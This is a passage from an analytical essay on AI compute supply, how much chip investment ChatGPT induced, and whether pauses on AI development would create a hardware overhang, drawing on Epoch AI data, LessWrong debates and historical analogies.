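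Both accounts could be right about different companies or different months, since one customer may be waiting for chips while another has chips and is waiting for a building. A year after Nadella's remark, Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Chips in a warehouse are a hardware overhang in the most literal sense, since their owners have paid for them but aren't using them. No company can train anything on them until they are connected to power. Once the data center opens, companies can use them to scale up training, so any estimate of how far AI could jump next year should include them.

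### How long it takes to add supply

The delay between deciding to build something and being able to use it is its lead time. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimated how lead times lengthen as a laboratory spends more:

| What the laboratory needs | Total investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
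| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Upgrading a chip factory takes two years, mainly because the specialised equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The factory then has to install it and learn to make chips with few defects. A new factory also needs a site, permits and a building, and the permits alone can take years.

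xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one or two years would have been normal. Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion data centre to take four or five years. A company can shorten the wait by starting on permits before it has the money or by putting up several buildings at once, but it can do little to speed up the delivery of a machine that only one supplier makes.

Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. Because investors don't know how much money AI will make, they would sensibly pay for a tenfold expansion and see whether it is profitable before funding the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Longer lead times delay the results of each stage, and these delays accumulate.

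At the time, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power and was expanding it 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth in about 2030, or about 2035 once Epoch included the longer waits.

The forecast applies to a laboratory's total computing power, not directly to its largest training run. A laboratory could keep growing its training runs 5x a year for another year or two by moving chips from other work. Slower growth in total computing power would then appear first as a shortage of chips for experiments and customers, and only later as slower growth in training runs.

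By late 2026, spending showed little sign of slowing. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the five largest companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter, compared with the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February. Computing power added per quarter was still growing about 2.5x a year. Hints of a further slowdown within that period weren't statistically significant and may only have reflected a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

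Companies also invested less cautiously than the argument assumes. A company that signs contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars isn't waiting to see how its last data centre performed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the company would miss the opportunity if it waited.

Financial pressure may yet make the companies more careful. The four companies in Fitzgerald's count had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the latest quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after reporting its results, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. If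 shareholders demand evidence of profit before each new round of building, the pattern Epoch described could appear a few years later than expected.

The physical part of Epoch's argument has held up better. In February 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he saw no relief from the shortage until 2028. Alderson expects large numbers of new factories to open that year, more than five years after ChatGPT's release.

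### How quickly the stock responds

Over a few months, the supply of computing power is roughly fixed. Companies can move chips around and finish data centres that are nearly complete, but new orders won't produce many more chips in that time. This was less true in 2023, when existing factories had room to make more AI chips and sales of computing power grew sixfold in a year. A similar increase in demand in 2026 would mostly have raised prices at first, because many factories were already full.

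Once new supply arrives, it quickly changes the total stock of computing power. If the stock grows 2.5x a year and few chips wear out, 60% of it is less than a year old. Suppose the stock is 100 units today and would grow to 250, 625 and 1,563 over the next three years, but a new AI product then leads companies to order 50% more chips than they had planned.

If these orders take two years to arrive, they don't affect the stock before then. But during the third year, factories deliver 1,406 units instead of 938, and the stock ends the year 30% larger than it would have been. If there is enough slack for the orders to arrive after six months, the stock is 18% larger at the end of the first year and 45% larger at the end of the third. Once the orders start arriving, the new chips soon outnumber the old ones.

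Treating chip supply as independent of AI progress therefore becomes a poor approximation somewhere between one and three years, depending on how much spare factory capacity exists when demand changes. Beyond about five years, it makes little sense, because companies can build new factories and power plants. Someone worried about a six-month delay can reasonably take most of the chips as given, but anyone who extrapolates the growth of the 2020s across a delay of five or ten years assumes that investors would keep building at the same pace regardless of what AI systems could do.

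## How much of the surge did ChatGPT cause?

Spending on AI chips rose steeply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but some of that rise would have happened anyway. OpenAI was already working on GPT-4, which it released 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Google had a chatbot of its own, and Nvidia had just launched a much better chip. ChatGPT's effect is the difference between what companies spent and what they would have spent without its release, and nobody can observe the second amount.

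An event can also bring investment forward without creating any. Suppose a company plans to buy $1 billion of chips in 2024 and ChatGPT leads it to buy them in 2023 instead. Its spending in 2023 rises by $1 billion, but by the end of 2024 it owns about as many chips as it would have owned anyway. The distinction is harder to see in a growing industry, because a boom that starts three months early makes spending higher at every later date, perhaps by tens of billions of dollars, even though the industry is only three months ahead of where it would have been.

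### A guess of $10 billion

In January 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He was commenting on Paul Christiano's defence of his own work on RLHF, the training method based on human ratings.

Christiano found this unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT made such an impression because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would soon have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought that anyone who applied Habryka's way of assigning credit consistently would hand out far more than 100% of the credit, because Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI, the invention of transformers and the release of GPT-3 had all affected investment too.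 He preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding about what counted as AI investment. Habryka included all spending on AI, even Google's internal budgets, and estimated the 2023 total at $200–500 billion. He guessed that investment varies by about 50% between years and that half of this variation depends on which products succeed. The variation due to products would then be $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. He thought even 40% wouldn't be crazy for the most successful AI product in years.

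Another commenter thought the total was too high. The commenter calculated that for four big technology companies to invest $50 billion each, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. Epoch AI's figures also suggest that Habryka's upper estimate was too high, since they imply that the five largest spenders had capex of about $140 billion a year in early 2023, including warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. That figure leaves out salaries and start-ups, so it isn't enough to determine the total, but a smaller total would make $10 billion a larger proportional increase.

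Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion on Habryka's broad count, a rise of 2–5%. He estimated that a rise of that size in total investment could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The effect is small because the industry grows fast. If the compute stock grows 2.43x a year, as in the stock model, it grows by 2–5% in about one to three weeks.

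Taking everything into account, Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, which he described as not enormously far from Christiano's estimate.

### Why the estimates differ

Habryka expected the new money to go toward AGI more directly than most AI spending does. He had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, so he counted ChatGPT's $10 billion as three to five times more effective than average. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by that factor gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than the money alone would suggest.

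He worried more about the number of companies racing than about the money. Google and Microsoft seemed to him less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and he expected regulation to be harder once both were committed to AI. An estimate based on dollars leaves out both effects. A commenter replied that large companies often want regulation, because they can afford to comply with it and smaller competitors can't.

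Christiano's main correction was for replaceability, meaning how readily something else would have had the same effect. The stock model shows how much this correction matters. The table assumes that without ChatGPT another product would have set off an identical boom some weeks later, and that AGI arrives when there is enough computing power for it. It gives the resulting delay to AGI, first with fixed algorithms and then with algorithmic improvements that halve the required computing power every year.

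| Delay to the boom | Delay to AGI, fixed algorithms | Delay to AGI, improving algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 15 weeks (GPT-4's release) | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 1 year | 34 weeks | 19 weeks |

Assuming that algorithms improve, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that ChatGPT brought the boom forward by about 3 to 11 weeks, and Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks implies about five to ten months. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on investors, the corresponding estimate is about six weeks, between Christiano's and Habryka's.

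GPT-4 might not have fully replaced ChatGPT. Developers had had access to GPT-3 for more than two years without a comparable boom, and if OpenAI had offered GPT-4 in the same way, the public might have taken longer to notice. On the other hand, the table doesn't account for any investment that would have started before the replacement arrived. If half of the induced growth was already on its way in late 2022, the six-week figure falls to about three weeks.

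### Microsoft had started earlier

The largest single investment of early 2023 was the same size as Habryka's estimate. In January, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Microsoft was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had been considering a further investment since long before ChatGPT's release, so the investment can't simply be attributed to ChatGPT.

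Microsoft was preparing to invest more in OpenAI by April 2022, according to evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, worried in an internal email at the time that OpenAI would outgrow Microsoft, as Microsoft had outgrown IBM after supplying the software for IBM's personal computers. In October 2022, journalists reported talks about a larger stake, according to Semafor. By January 2023, the two companies had been discussing the deal for months, according to *Microsoft escalates talks with the chatbot threatening Google’s dominance* (Bass, 2023).

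ChatGPT could still have affected the terms. The email doesn't show that Microsoft had settled on $10 billion by April, and some of the documents sent to prospective investors, which valued OpenAI at $29 billion, may date from after ChatGPT's release. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, and by then the board knew how popular ChatGPT was. ChatGPT therefore accounts for at most part of the $10 billion.

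Microsoft's contribution also wasn't all new computing power. Nadella testified that the company couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams. This kind of investment affects who trains the models more than how many chips there are.

### Nvidia's forecast of May 2023

Nvidia's accounts show more clearly when demand changed. The company's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* reports data-centre revenue of $3.75 billion in the quarter to 1 May 2022 and $3.62 billion in the quarter to 29 January 2023, which included ChatGPT's first two months. Revenue rose to $4.28 billion in the following quarter, and the company attributed the rise to growing demand for generative AI and large language models.

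In May, Nvidia forecast total revenue of $11 billion for the next quarter, when analysts had been expecting $7.17 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia data center revenue, outlook strong due to AI infrastructure boom*. CRN's *Nvidia Stock Surges As Generative AI Frenzy Boosts Sales* paraphrases Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as attributing most of the growth in the quarter just ended to a spending frenzy that ChatGPT had set off.

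This is the most direct statement linking ChatGPT to chip orders, and it came from the company that received the orders. But GPT-4 had been out for ten weeks by the time of the forecast, so customers could have been responding to either. Kress was also explaining why sales had risen, not estimating how high they would have been a year later if OpenAI had released GPT-4 first.

Spending then grew far beyond what even the forecast suggested. After the forecast, Morningstar's *Nvidia Stock at a Glance* predicted that annual data-centre revenue would double from $15 billion to $30 billion by fiscal 2025. The actual figure was about $115 billion, nearly four times as much. Perhaps analysts underestimated how much spending ChatGPT had already made likely. It seems more plausible that much of the later spending depended on things that hadn't happened yet, such as better models and the revenue they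 earned. OpenAI, for example, had years of sales to point to by 2025.

Nvidia's figures also show why a dollar estimate can't settle the argument between Habryka and Christiano. If the same boom had started three months later, data-centre revenue in fiscal 2024, which ran to January 2024, would have been at least $10.8 billion below the actual $47.5 billion. The year would have lost its last quarter and gained another like the $3.62 billion quarter that came just before the fiscal year. Because sales were rising, the lost quarter's revenue was higher than $14.4 billion, the average of the last three quarters.

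So a delay of about three months, roughly the time between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, is enough to produce Habryka's $10 billion from Nvidia's sales alone. His figure looks reasonable, perhaps even low, as an estimate of extra spending in 2023, and it is compatible with Christiano's belief that something else would soon have closed the gap. The calculation assumes that chip supply would have grown on the same schedule, three months later. But Nvidia was already preparing to make more H100s, so more chips might have been available when the orders came, and sales might have caught up faster.

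### What share prices can show

Economists often use event studies to isolate the effect of news on a company's share price. They predict how the price would normally have moved over a few days, given the rest of the market, and attribute the remaining movement to the news.

*Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) found that ChatGPT's release had no statistically significant effect on the share prices of Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI also had little effect on its share price. Investors did respond when Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its search engine and browser, and when Apple added it to the iPhone's software.

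*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found a quicker response by comparing companies according to how much of their employees' work generative AI might do. Buying shares in the most exposed companies and shorting the least exposed would have earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The two results are compatible, since investors could expect AI to cut some companies' labour costs without expecting the five technology giants to profit from it.

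*A trillion dollars race* found that companies that mentioned ChatGPT in their regulatory filings between January and May 2023 also had unusual share-price movements. Technology companies consistently gained, while financial and energy companies faced greater risks. But companies choose when to mention ChatGPT, and may do so alongside other good news.

None of these studies measures spending on chips. A higher share price can make it easier to raise money, but the big cloud companies were mostly paying for data centres out of their own earnings. The studies also can't show whether another release would soon have had the same effect as ChatGPT. If ChatGPT revealed how good language models had already become, share prices would move on the day investors found out, even if they would have learned the same thing from GPT-4 15 weeks later. Terada's null result for the release is evidence against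 the idea that investors grasped its importance at once. It fits a slower process in which Microsoft's and Google's products helped convince them.

### How much of it was RLHF?

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. By his numbers, RLHF would account for at least $5 billion of investment and four to eight weeks.

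Christiano compared two OpenAI models from before ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and he thought the second was only modestly better. He gave more credit to the chat format, easy public access and improvements in the underlying model since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. But one reader, who had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, remembered noticing on ChatGPT's first day that it was much better at conversation. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF.

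Habryka thought RLHF mattered most for stopping a chatbot from saying things that would embarrass its owner. In February 2023 he found an apparent test case in Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. It behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable, and Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Christiano answered that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

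Gwern pointed out that Sydney could also search the web, and that a model's average score on ordinary tasks reveals little about how it behaves when users try to provoke it. That weakens Christiano's comparison of the two OpenAI models, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares about its worst answers as well as its typical ones. But we have only a guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney, so one bad chatbot can't show that half of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF.

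Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about whether RLHF itself was replaceable. Habryka noted that the only other laboratory to have built the systems needed to use it was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have stopped if persuaded that RLHF was speeding up commercialisation.

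Habryka also objected that people who defended RLHF had told him their work made a real difference, so it seemed inconsistent to say afterwards that others would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that the benefit came from doing it early, so that safety researchers could start on the next problem. This is a fair answer, but replaceability then has to apply to the harms as well as the benefits. If commercial researchers would have developed RLHF a year later, the early work gained safety researchers a year and could also have brought products forward by up to a year.

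Christiano estimated his own effect on AI progress in a footnote he added long after the post. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, though not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days, which is consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He didn't think bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did major harm, partly because few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week then meant losing little of that work.

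### Many small shares

A single safety technique's effect on AGI timelines is the product of several factors. If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by six weeks, RLHF accounted for 30% of that, and a quarter of RLHF's contribution would have been missing without safety researchers' work on it, then their work brought AGI forward by about three days. If ChatGPT's effect was instead 12 weeks, RLHF accounted for half of it, as Habryka believes, and nobody else would have done the safety researchers' work, the figure is six weeks.

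Many small effects can add up to a large one. If 50 techniques each raise investment by 1%, together they raise it by 64%, even though the people who work on each technique can truthfully describe its effect as small.

But adding up counterfactual effects only works if the techniques are independent. Suppose a chatbot needs either RLHF or careful imitation training before anybody will pay for it. Removing one technique changes nothing, because the company can use the other, but removing both eliminates the product. The separate effects add up to 0% of the investment the chatbot attracted, while the joint effect is 100%. If the chatbot instead needs both techniques, removing either one eliminates it, and the separate effects add up to 200%. This is how the credit people assign to individual causes can exceed the total, as Christiano complained.

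Christiano later conceded to Habryka that many things can each have a $10 billion effect on investment without exhausting the total, because causes that raise investment in some circumstances and lower it in others partly cancel. Independent variations combine as the square root of their number, so a hundred independent causes, each worth plus or minus $10 billion, produce a typical variation of only $100 billion. This cancellation doesn't happen when the causes all move investment in the same direction, as techniques that make AI more useful mostly do.

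A safety researcher who withholds one useful technique will therefore probably have little effect on chip building, especially if commercial researchers are close to finding a substitute. The effect would be much larger if everyone withheld every such technique, but safety researchers couldn't achieve this by themselves because they are a small share of the people making AI more useful.

The same reasoning applies to the dispute over premise 2. If GPT-4 would have drawn investors in without ChatGPT, ChatGPT's own effect was modest, but investment still depended on AI progress, because GPT-4 was AI progress too. In the stock model, withholding ChatGPT alone would have left about 7% fewer chips when AGI arrived. A policy that held back ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their competitors for three years would also have removed ChatGPT's replacements.

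## Would a pause in AI development also slow chip building?

People most often raise the objection about induced investment to defend a pause in AI development. Whether it succeeds depends on the kind of pause, because a company barred from training larger models can still have good reasons to buy chips. The table compares four policies, each lasting three years. As in the earlier examples, the compute stock starts at 100 units and the largest training run at 1 unit. Without any policy, the stock grows 2.43x a year and the largest run grows 5x a year.

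| Policy | Compute stock | Largest run | Room to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,435 | 125 | 11x |
| Cap on training runs, existing models stay on sale | 594 | 1 | 594x |
| No new models and no new deployment | 246 | 1 | 246x |
| One company stops, the rest continue | about 1,435 | 125 | 11x |
| No new AI chips, training unrestricted | 100 | 100 | 1x |

The figure of 594 applies if sales of existing models sustain half of the induced growth rate, and 246 applies if induced growth stops at once. The last row applies if no chips wear out and one project can obtain all of them.

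The cap on training leaves more than twice as much room to scale as the complete halt, because under the cap AI companies keep earning money and buying chips that they aren't allowed to use for larger training runs. So the objection is weakest for a cap on training, which Zach Stein-Perlman, in a post for AI Impacts, calls the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang.

### Capping training runs

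Analysts disagree about how much a cap would reduce chip buying. In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for AI development to slow, Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis told the L.A. Times that "there's not going to be a material slowdown" in growth, because current models could go on serving customers (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). Anthropic alone had reportedly taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, all from existing models.

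Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson predicted that if progress slows, the big cloud companies will "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have" (quoted in Roytburg 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when the company cut back on building warehouses and kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged.

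Both could be right, since sales can keep growing for a while after construction stops. But Epoch AI found that demand was growing about three times as fast as supply in 2026, so the cloud companies wouldn't have had much spare capacity. I expect a cap would reduce investment gradually, as existing models run out of new customers. Investors would also have a reason to build before the cap ends, because whoever owns the most chips when it ends can train the largest model.

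### Halting new models and new products

If companies can't release anything new either, they lose most of their reason to expand. Revenue from existing services might still pay for replacement chips and electricity, but a supplier has little reason to build a factory for a market that may not grow. Suppliers have overbuilt before. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the economics of data centres, reports that gas turbine makers greatly expanded production in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to surge, and that the excess capacity almost bankrupted them when demand collapsed.

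Capacity that has already been built remains after investors are disappointed. In a Federal Reserve article, Geng Li (2026) describes how the canal and railway booms of the 19th century ended in overinvestment and what he calls a capital overhang, meaning more capital than its owners can use profitably. The canals and railways remained available to anyone who found a use for them. Chips lose their value much sooner than canals, but three-year-old chips would still work when a pause ended.

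Chips already ordered would also keep arriving during a halt. If delivery takes two years and nobody cancels, the stock keeps growing at 2.43x a year for the first two years, to 590, and slows to 1.35x only in the third. It ends at about 797, instead of the 246 it would reach if growth slowed immediately. A halt shorter than two years would hardly affect the number of chips available when it ended.

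Whether investors know when a pause will end affects chip supply more after the pause than during it. If everybody knows the pause will last three years, companies can start ordering again after the first year, and new chips will begin to arrive just as it ends. If nobody knows, most companies will probably wait, and chip deliveries won't recover until two years after the pause. An open-ended pause that lasts until developers meet some safety standard would therefore discourage chip building more than one with a fixed end date, unless investors can guess when that will happen.

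### A pause by one company or one country

When one company stops, its rivals can take over its customers and bid for its chips, so total investment hardly changes. The analyst Dan Ives made this point about the September calls for a slowdown, arguing that Meta and others would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that China was not slowing down. Roytburg notes that the Chinese laboratory Z.AI raised another $5 billion that weekend.

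A pause in one country could slow chip building more if many of the chip buyers are based there. The biggest spenders on data centres are American, so an American pause would remove a lot of demand. But chip companies could redirect some sales abroad, and AI companies might move to another country.

A national pause is also one of the most likely kinds to end abruptly. Stein-Perlman mentions a "Sputnik moment", when a rival country's progress frightens the government into lifting its restrictions. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* pointed out that the leaders of the USA, Israel, China and Russia all speak of AI as a technology they must have. If they believe this, they would find it hard to maintain a pause while other countries advanced, and those countries' orders would have added to the stock of chips in the meantime.

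### Limiting the chips

A limit on chip production stops the compute stock from growing whether or not investors lose interest, so its effect doesn't depend on the objection being right. AI Impacts says the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to policies that make computing power more expensive. In the table's last row, training runs that grow 5x a year use all 100 units in less than three years, after which no one can scale further.

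Such a limit might be practical to enforce. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives people who want to restrain it significant leverage. But if governments limit sales of AI chips while companies go on building factories that make chips for phones and other products, those factories could switch to AI chips when the limit ends. A limit on new chips also wouldn't prevent people from running many copies of an AI on existing ones.

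### Would developers catch up afterwards?

Room to scale measures only how large a jump the hardware permits. In Stein-Perlman's analysis, limiting training runs leads to unusually fast progress later only if two conditions hold. First, the policy must end suddenly or developers must evade it. Second, developers must then be able to get most of the way back to where they would have been.

Suppose a cap holds the largest run at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years. If developers catch up completely, their first run after the cap uses 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP and produces about as good a model as they would have had without the cap. If they only resume from where they stopped, they need another year to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and AI stays three years behind its old schedule. Stein-Perlman thinks the outcome would fall somewhere between these two but doesn't claim to know where.

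One of his tests is to ask how good GPT-4 would have been if someone had done an equally large training run in 2018. If it would have been much worse, developers need more than hardware to catch up. They also learn from each run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if they did one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before.

A pause also weakens the feedback that drives AI development. Progress brings in revenue, attracts investment and researchers, produces tools that speed up research, and generates data about how people use AI. Stein-Perlman therefore considers full catch-up even less realistic than the lack of practice alone would suggest. He also allows that frightening capabilities can make people less willing to build AI, a reaction that a pause might also prevent.

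How much feedback a pause removes also depends on its type. Under a cap that leaves products on sale, companies keep their revenue and user data, and probably most of their staff. They would come closer to catching up than after a complete halt, which is a second reason to worry more about the 594x in the table than the 246x.

The same uncertainty affects a company that wants to pause alone. If catching up is easy, the company can stop for a year and soon be back near the front, but if it can only resume from where it stopped, it has lost a year of progress. So someone who warns that a pause would end in a rapid jump has less reason to warn that a company that pauses will fall permanently behind.

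A government could repeal a cap or let it expire, or a court could strike it down. Developers could also evade it, and enforcement gets harder as the compute stock grows and more organisations can afford a run of the forbidden size. Stein-Perlman advises governments to plan for what follows a cap, for example by requiring safety tests of large runs or by raising the cap gradually. If the cap rose tenfold each year, developers would need almost three years to use up 594x of room, even with no further chips.

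### A model in which pausing backfires

Slower chip growth doesn't rule out a faster takeoff if a pause holds back software as well. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* tries to capture this by adding up three sources of progress:

capability = log(investment) + log(computation per dollar) + log(capability per computation)

Takeoff begins when the sum reaches 36, which represents the equivalent of 10³⁶ FLOP. Each source has a limited pool of further improvement, which *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* calls an overhang. For example, the pool for investment is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. Before takeoff, developers use up 0.37% of what remains in each pool every tenth of a year, a rate the author chose so that takeoff would begin around 2040. After takeoff begins, the basic rate is 100 times higher, adjusted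 for how long each kind of improvement takes.

Software improves fastest during takeoff because AI systems can do the research, and a bigger training cluster can run more copies of them. In the model, investing 100 times as much lets a developer run ten times as many copies, but the copies partly duplicate one another's work, so software progress is only about 3.2 times as fast.

The results depend mainly on the threshold of 36. If investment contributes one more order of magnitude before takeoff, software needs to contribute one less, which leaves one more order of magnitude of software progress for AI researchers to find very quickly. Tripling the rate at which developers use up the investment pool before takeoff raises the maximum speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. When the model includes the number of AI researchers, the maximum rises from 24 to 52.

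These results come from faster spending, not from a simulated pause. The author argues that a pause would have a similar effect if it mainly slowed software research, because more software improvements would then be left for the takeoff. If spending would reach its maximum before takeoff anyway, investing earlier doesn't change takeoff speed.

The author spent 33 hours on the post, set several constants arbitrarily, and calls the speeds "much more illustrative than predictive". The model may also exaggerate how much additional AI researchers help. When the author raised investment in Tom Davidson's more detailed takeoff model, the results moved in the same direction, but that is only a rough check.

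One reader thought the model underestimated the benefit of spending more today because it keeps the investment pool at a fixed size. The reader argued that the pool doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips. On this view, the largest training run is limited by the share of the world's chips it already uses, and developers who scale up quickly give the pool less time to grow. The author found this interesting and promised to see whether the model could easily include it.

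For a pause, the correction goes in the opposite direction. If the pool doubles every two years, it becomes four times as large during a four-year pause, an increase of 0.6 orders of magnitude. But this assumes that chip purchases continue at the old pace, which critics of premise 2 deny. If the pause halves the growth rate, the increase is 0.3 orders of magnitude.

The model also supports the objection more generally. If spending, hardware and software all stop together, takeoff comes later but no faster. If spending falls while software research continues, takeoff should be slower than without the pause, because researchers will already have found more of the software improvements. A pause makes takeoff faster only when it slows software more than spending and chips. Another reader added that technical limits determine takeoff speed only if nobody controls development, and that a pause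 might help people gain control.

### What happened with other technologies

In research for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for trends that stopped and then jumped back to their old path. He checked 135 entries in a database of technology costs and production, and 21 case studies of sudden progress, and found only one partial precedent, the land speed record.

Optical cables come closest to the pattern that hardware-overhang arguments predict, but their progress paused because of technical difficulties with the cables. Moving to a new generation of cable usually took one major change, and the fourth generation needed three at once. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress as physicists exhausted one design and invented the next. Neither case involved outsiders stopping the work while its inputs kept improving.

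Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years, and foreign producers kept making alcohol, so American producers might have returned with much lower costs. He couldn't find usable price data to test this. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost, although tastes and incomes had also changed.

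His last example is nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, but nobody expects the millionfold drop that extending the 1960s trend to the present would imply. These expectations fit the objection well, because an industry that hardly builds reactors doesn't gain the experience that made them cheaper. But the example only shows what people expect, since nobody has lifted the rules.

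Another of Heninger's explanations for finding so little is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. Biologists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines after the Asilomar conference in 1975. If an AI pause ended like that, it wouldn't meet Stein-Perlman's condition of a sudden end. Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace, but still considered an overhang plausible enough to worry about.

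A reader of the AI Impacts post replied that many technologies advance only through research on the technology itself, so they have nothing to catch up with after a pause. The reader argued that AI progress may instead be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. This is a good reason not to infer much about AI from optical cables or alcohol. But the reader assumes that somebody other than AI companies would pay to make chips cheaper.

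Another reader suggested the Washington Naval Treaty, under which the great powers limited their battleships between the world wars. Several countries kept improving aircraft during that time, and the United States built carriers to launch them in the Second World War. The American navy's tonnage rose from about 2 million to 11 million between 1940 and 1945. In the discussion of the AI Impacts post, Heninger reported that the data showed something like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other powers. The data mixed warships with support ships, and some figures were wrong by a factor of ten. Someone else pointed out that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. The effect of lifting the limits therefore can't be separated in this case from the effect of needing a larger navy.

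### When research on algorithms continues

The critic who debated the user yams on LessWrong was worried about a pause that comes only after mass unemployment and limits computing power but not research on algorithms. Such a pause would give researchers a strong incentive to get dangerous capabilities out of the computing power still allowed.

How long the limit works depends on how far AI is from being dangerous when the pause begins. At the rates in the studies cited earlier, the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. The limit would then work for one and a half to two and a half years if the dangerous system needs four times as much computation as the limit allows, and for five to nine years if it needs 100 times as much. AI that can do much of the research itself would shorten both periods.

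Part of the disagreement was therefore about when a pause would start. yams thought a frightening incident could make a pause popular before mass unemployment did. yams also believed that existing technology could automate more than 30% of work in developed countries if the economics improved a little, so unemployment could trigger a pause while AI was still far from automating AI research. The critic thought existing systems were too unreliable for that and put the share at no more than 1%. The critic also expected AI companies to automate their own research before most people noticed, and so thought the margin at the start of the pause would be small.

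PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, acknowledges in *Pausing AI development might go wrong* that better training data, algorithms or ways of running a model can greatly improve its performance. To keep the same margin, a government would have to lower its compute limit over time, roughly by half each year. Growth in the stock of chips matters less here. It lets more organisations reach the limit and run more copies of whatever they build, but better algorithms would break the pause even if the stock never grew.

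Researchers might also find more radical ways to save computing power once they can't expect to have more of it next year. One LessWrong reader thought some of those methods would still work at large scale, so developers would end up further ahead when the limit was lifted. Stein-Perlman was sceptical, because AI companies already have every reason to look for better algorithms, and people who build larger training runs can't simply switch to inventing them. The reader answered that a company planning to double its computing power looks for different improvements than one that must make do with what it has. Neither offered strong evidence. In the backfire model, savings found during a pause may break the pause sooner but leave fewer to be found in a later takeoff.

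### The pauses of 2026

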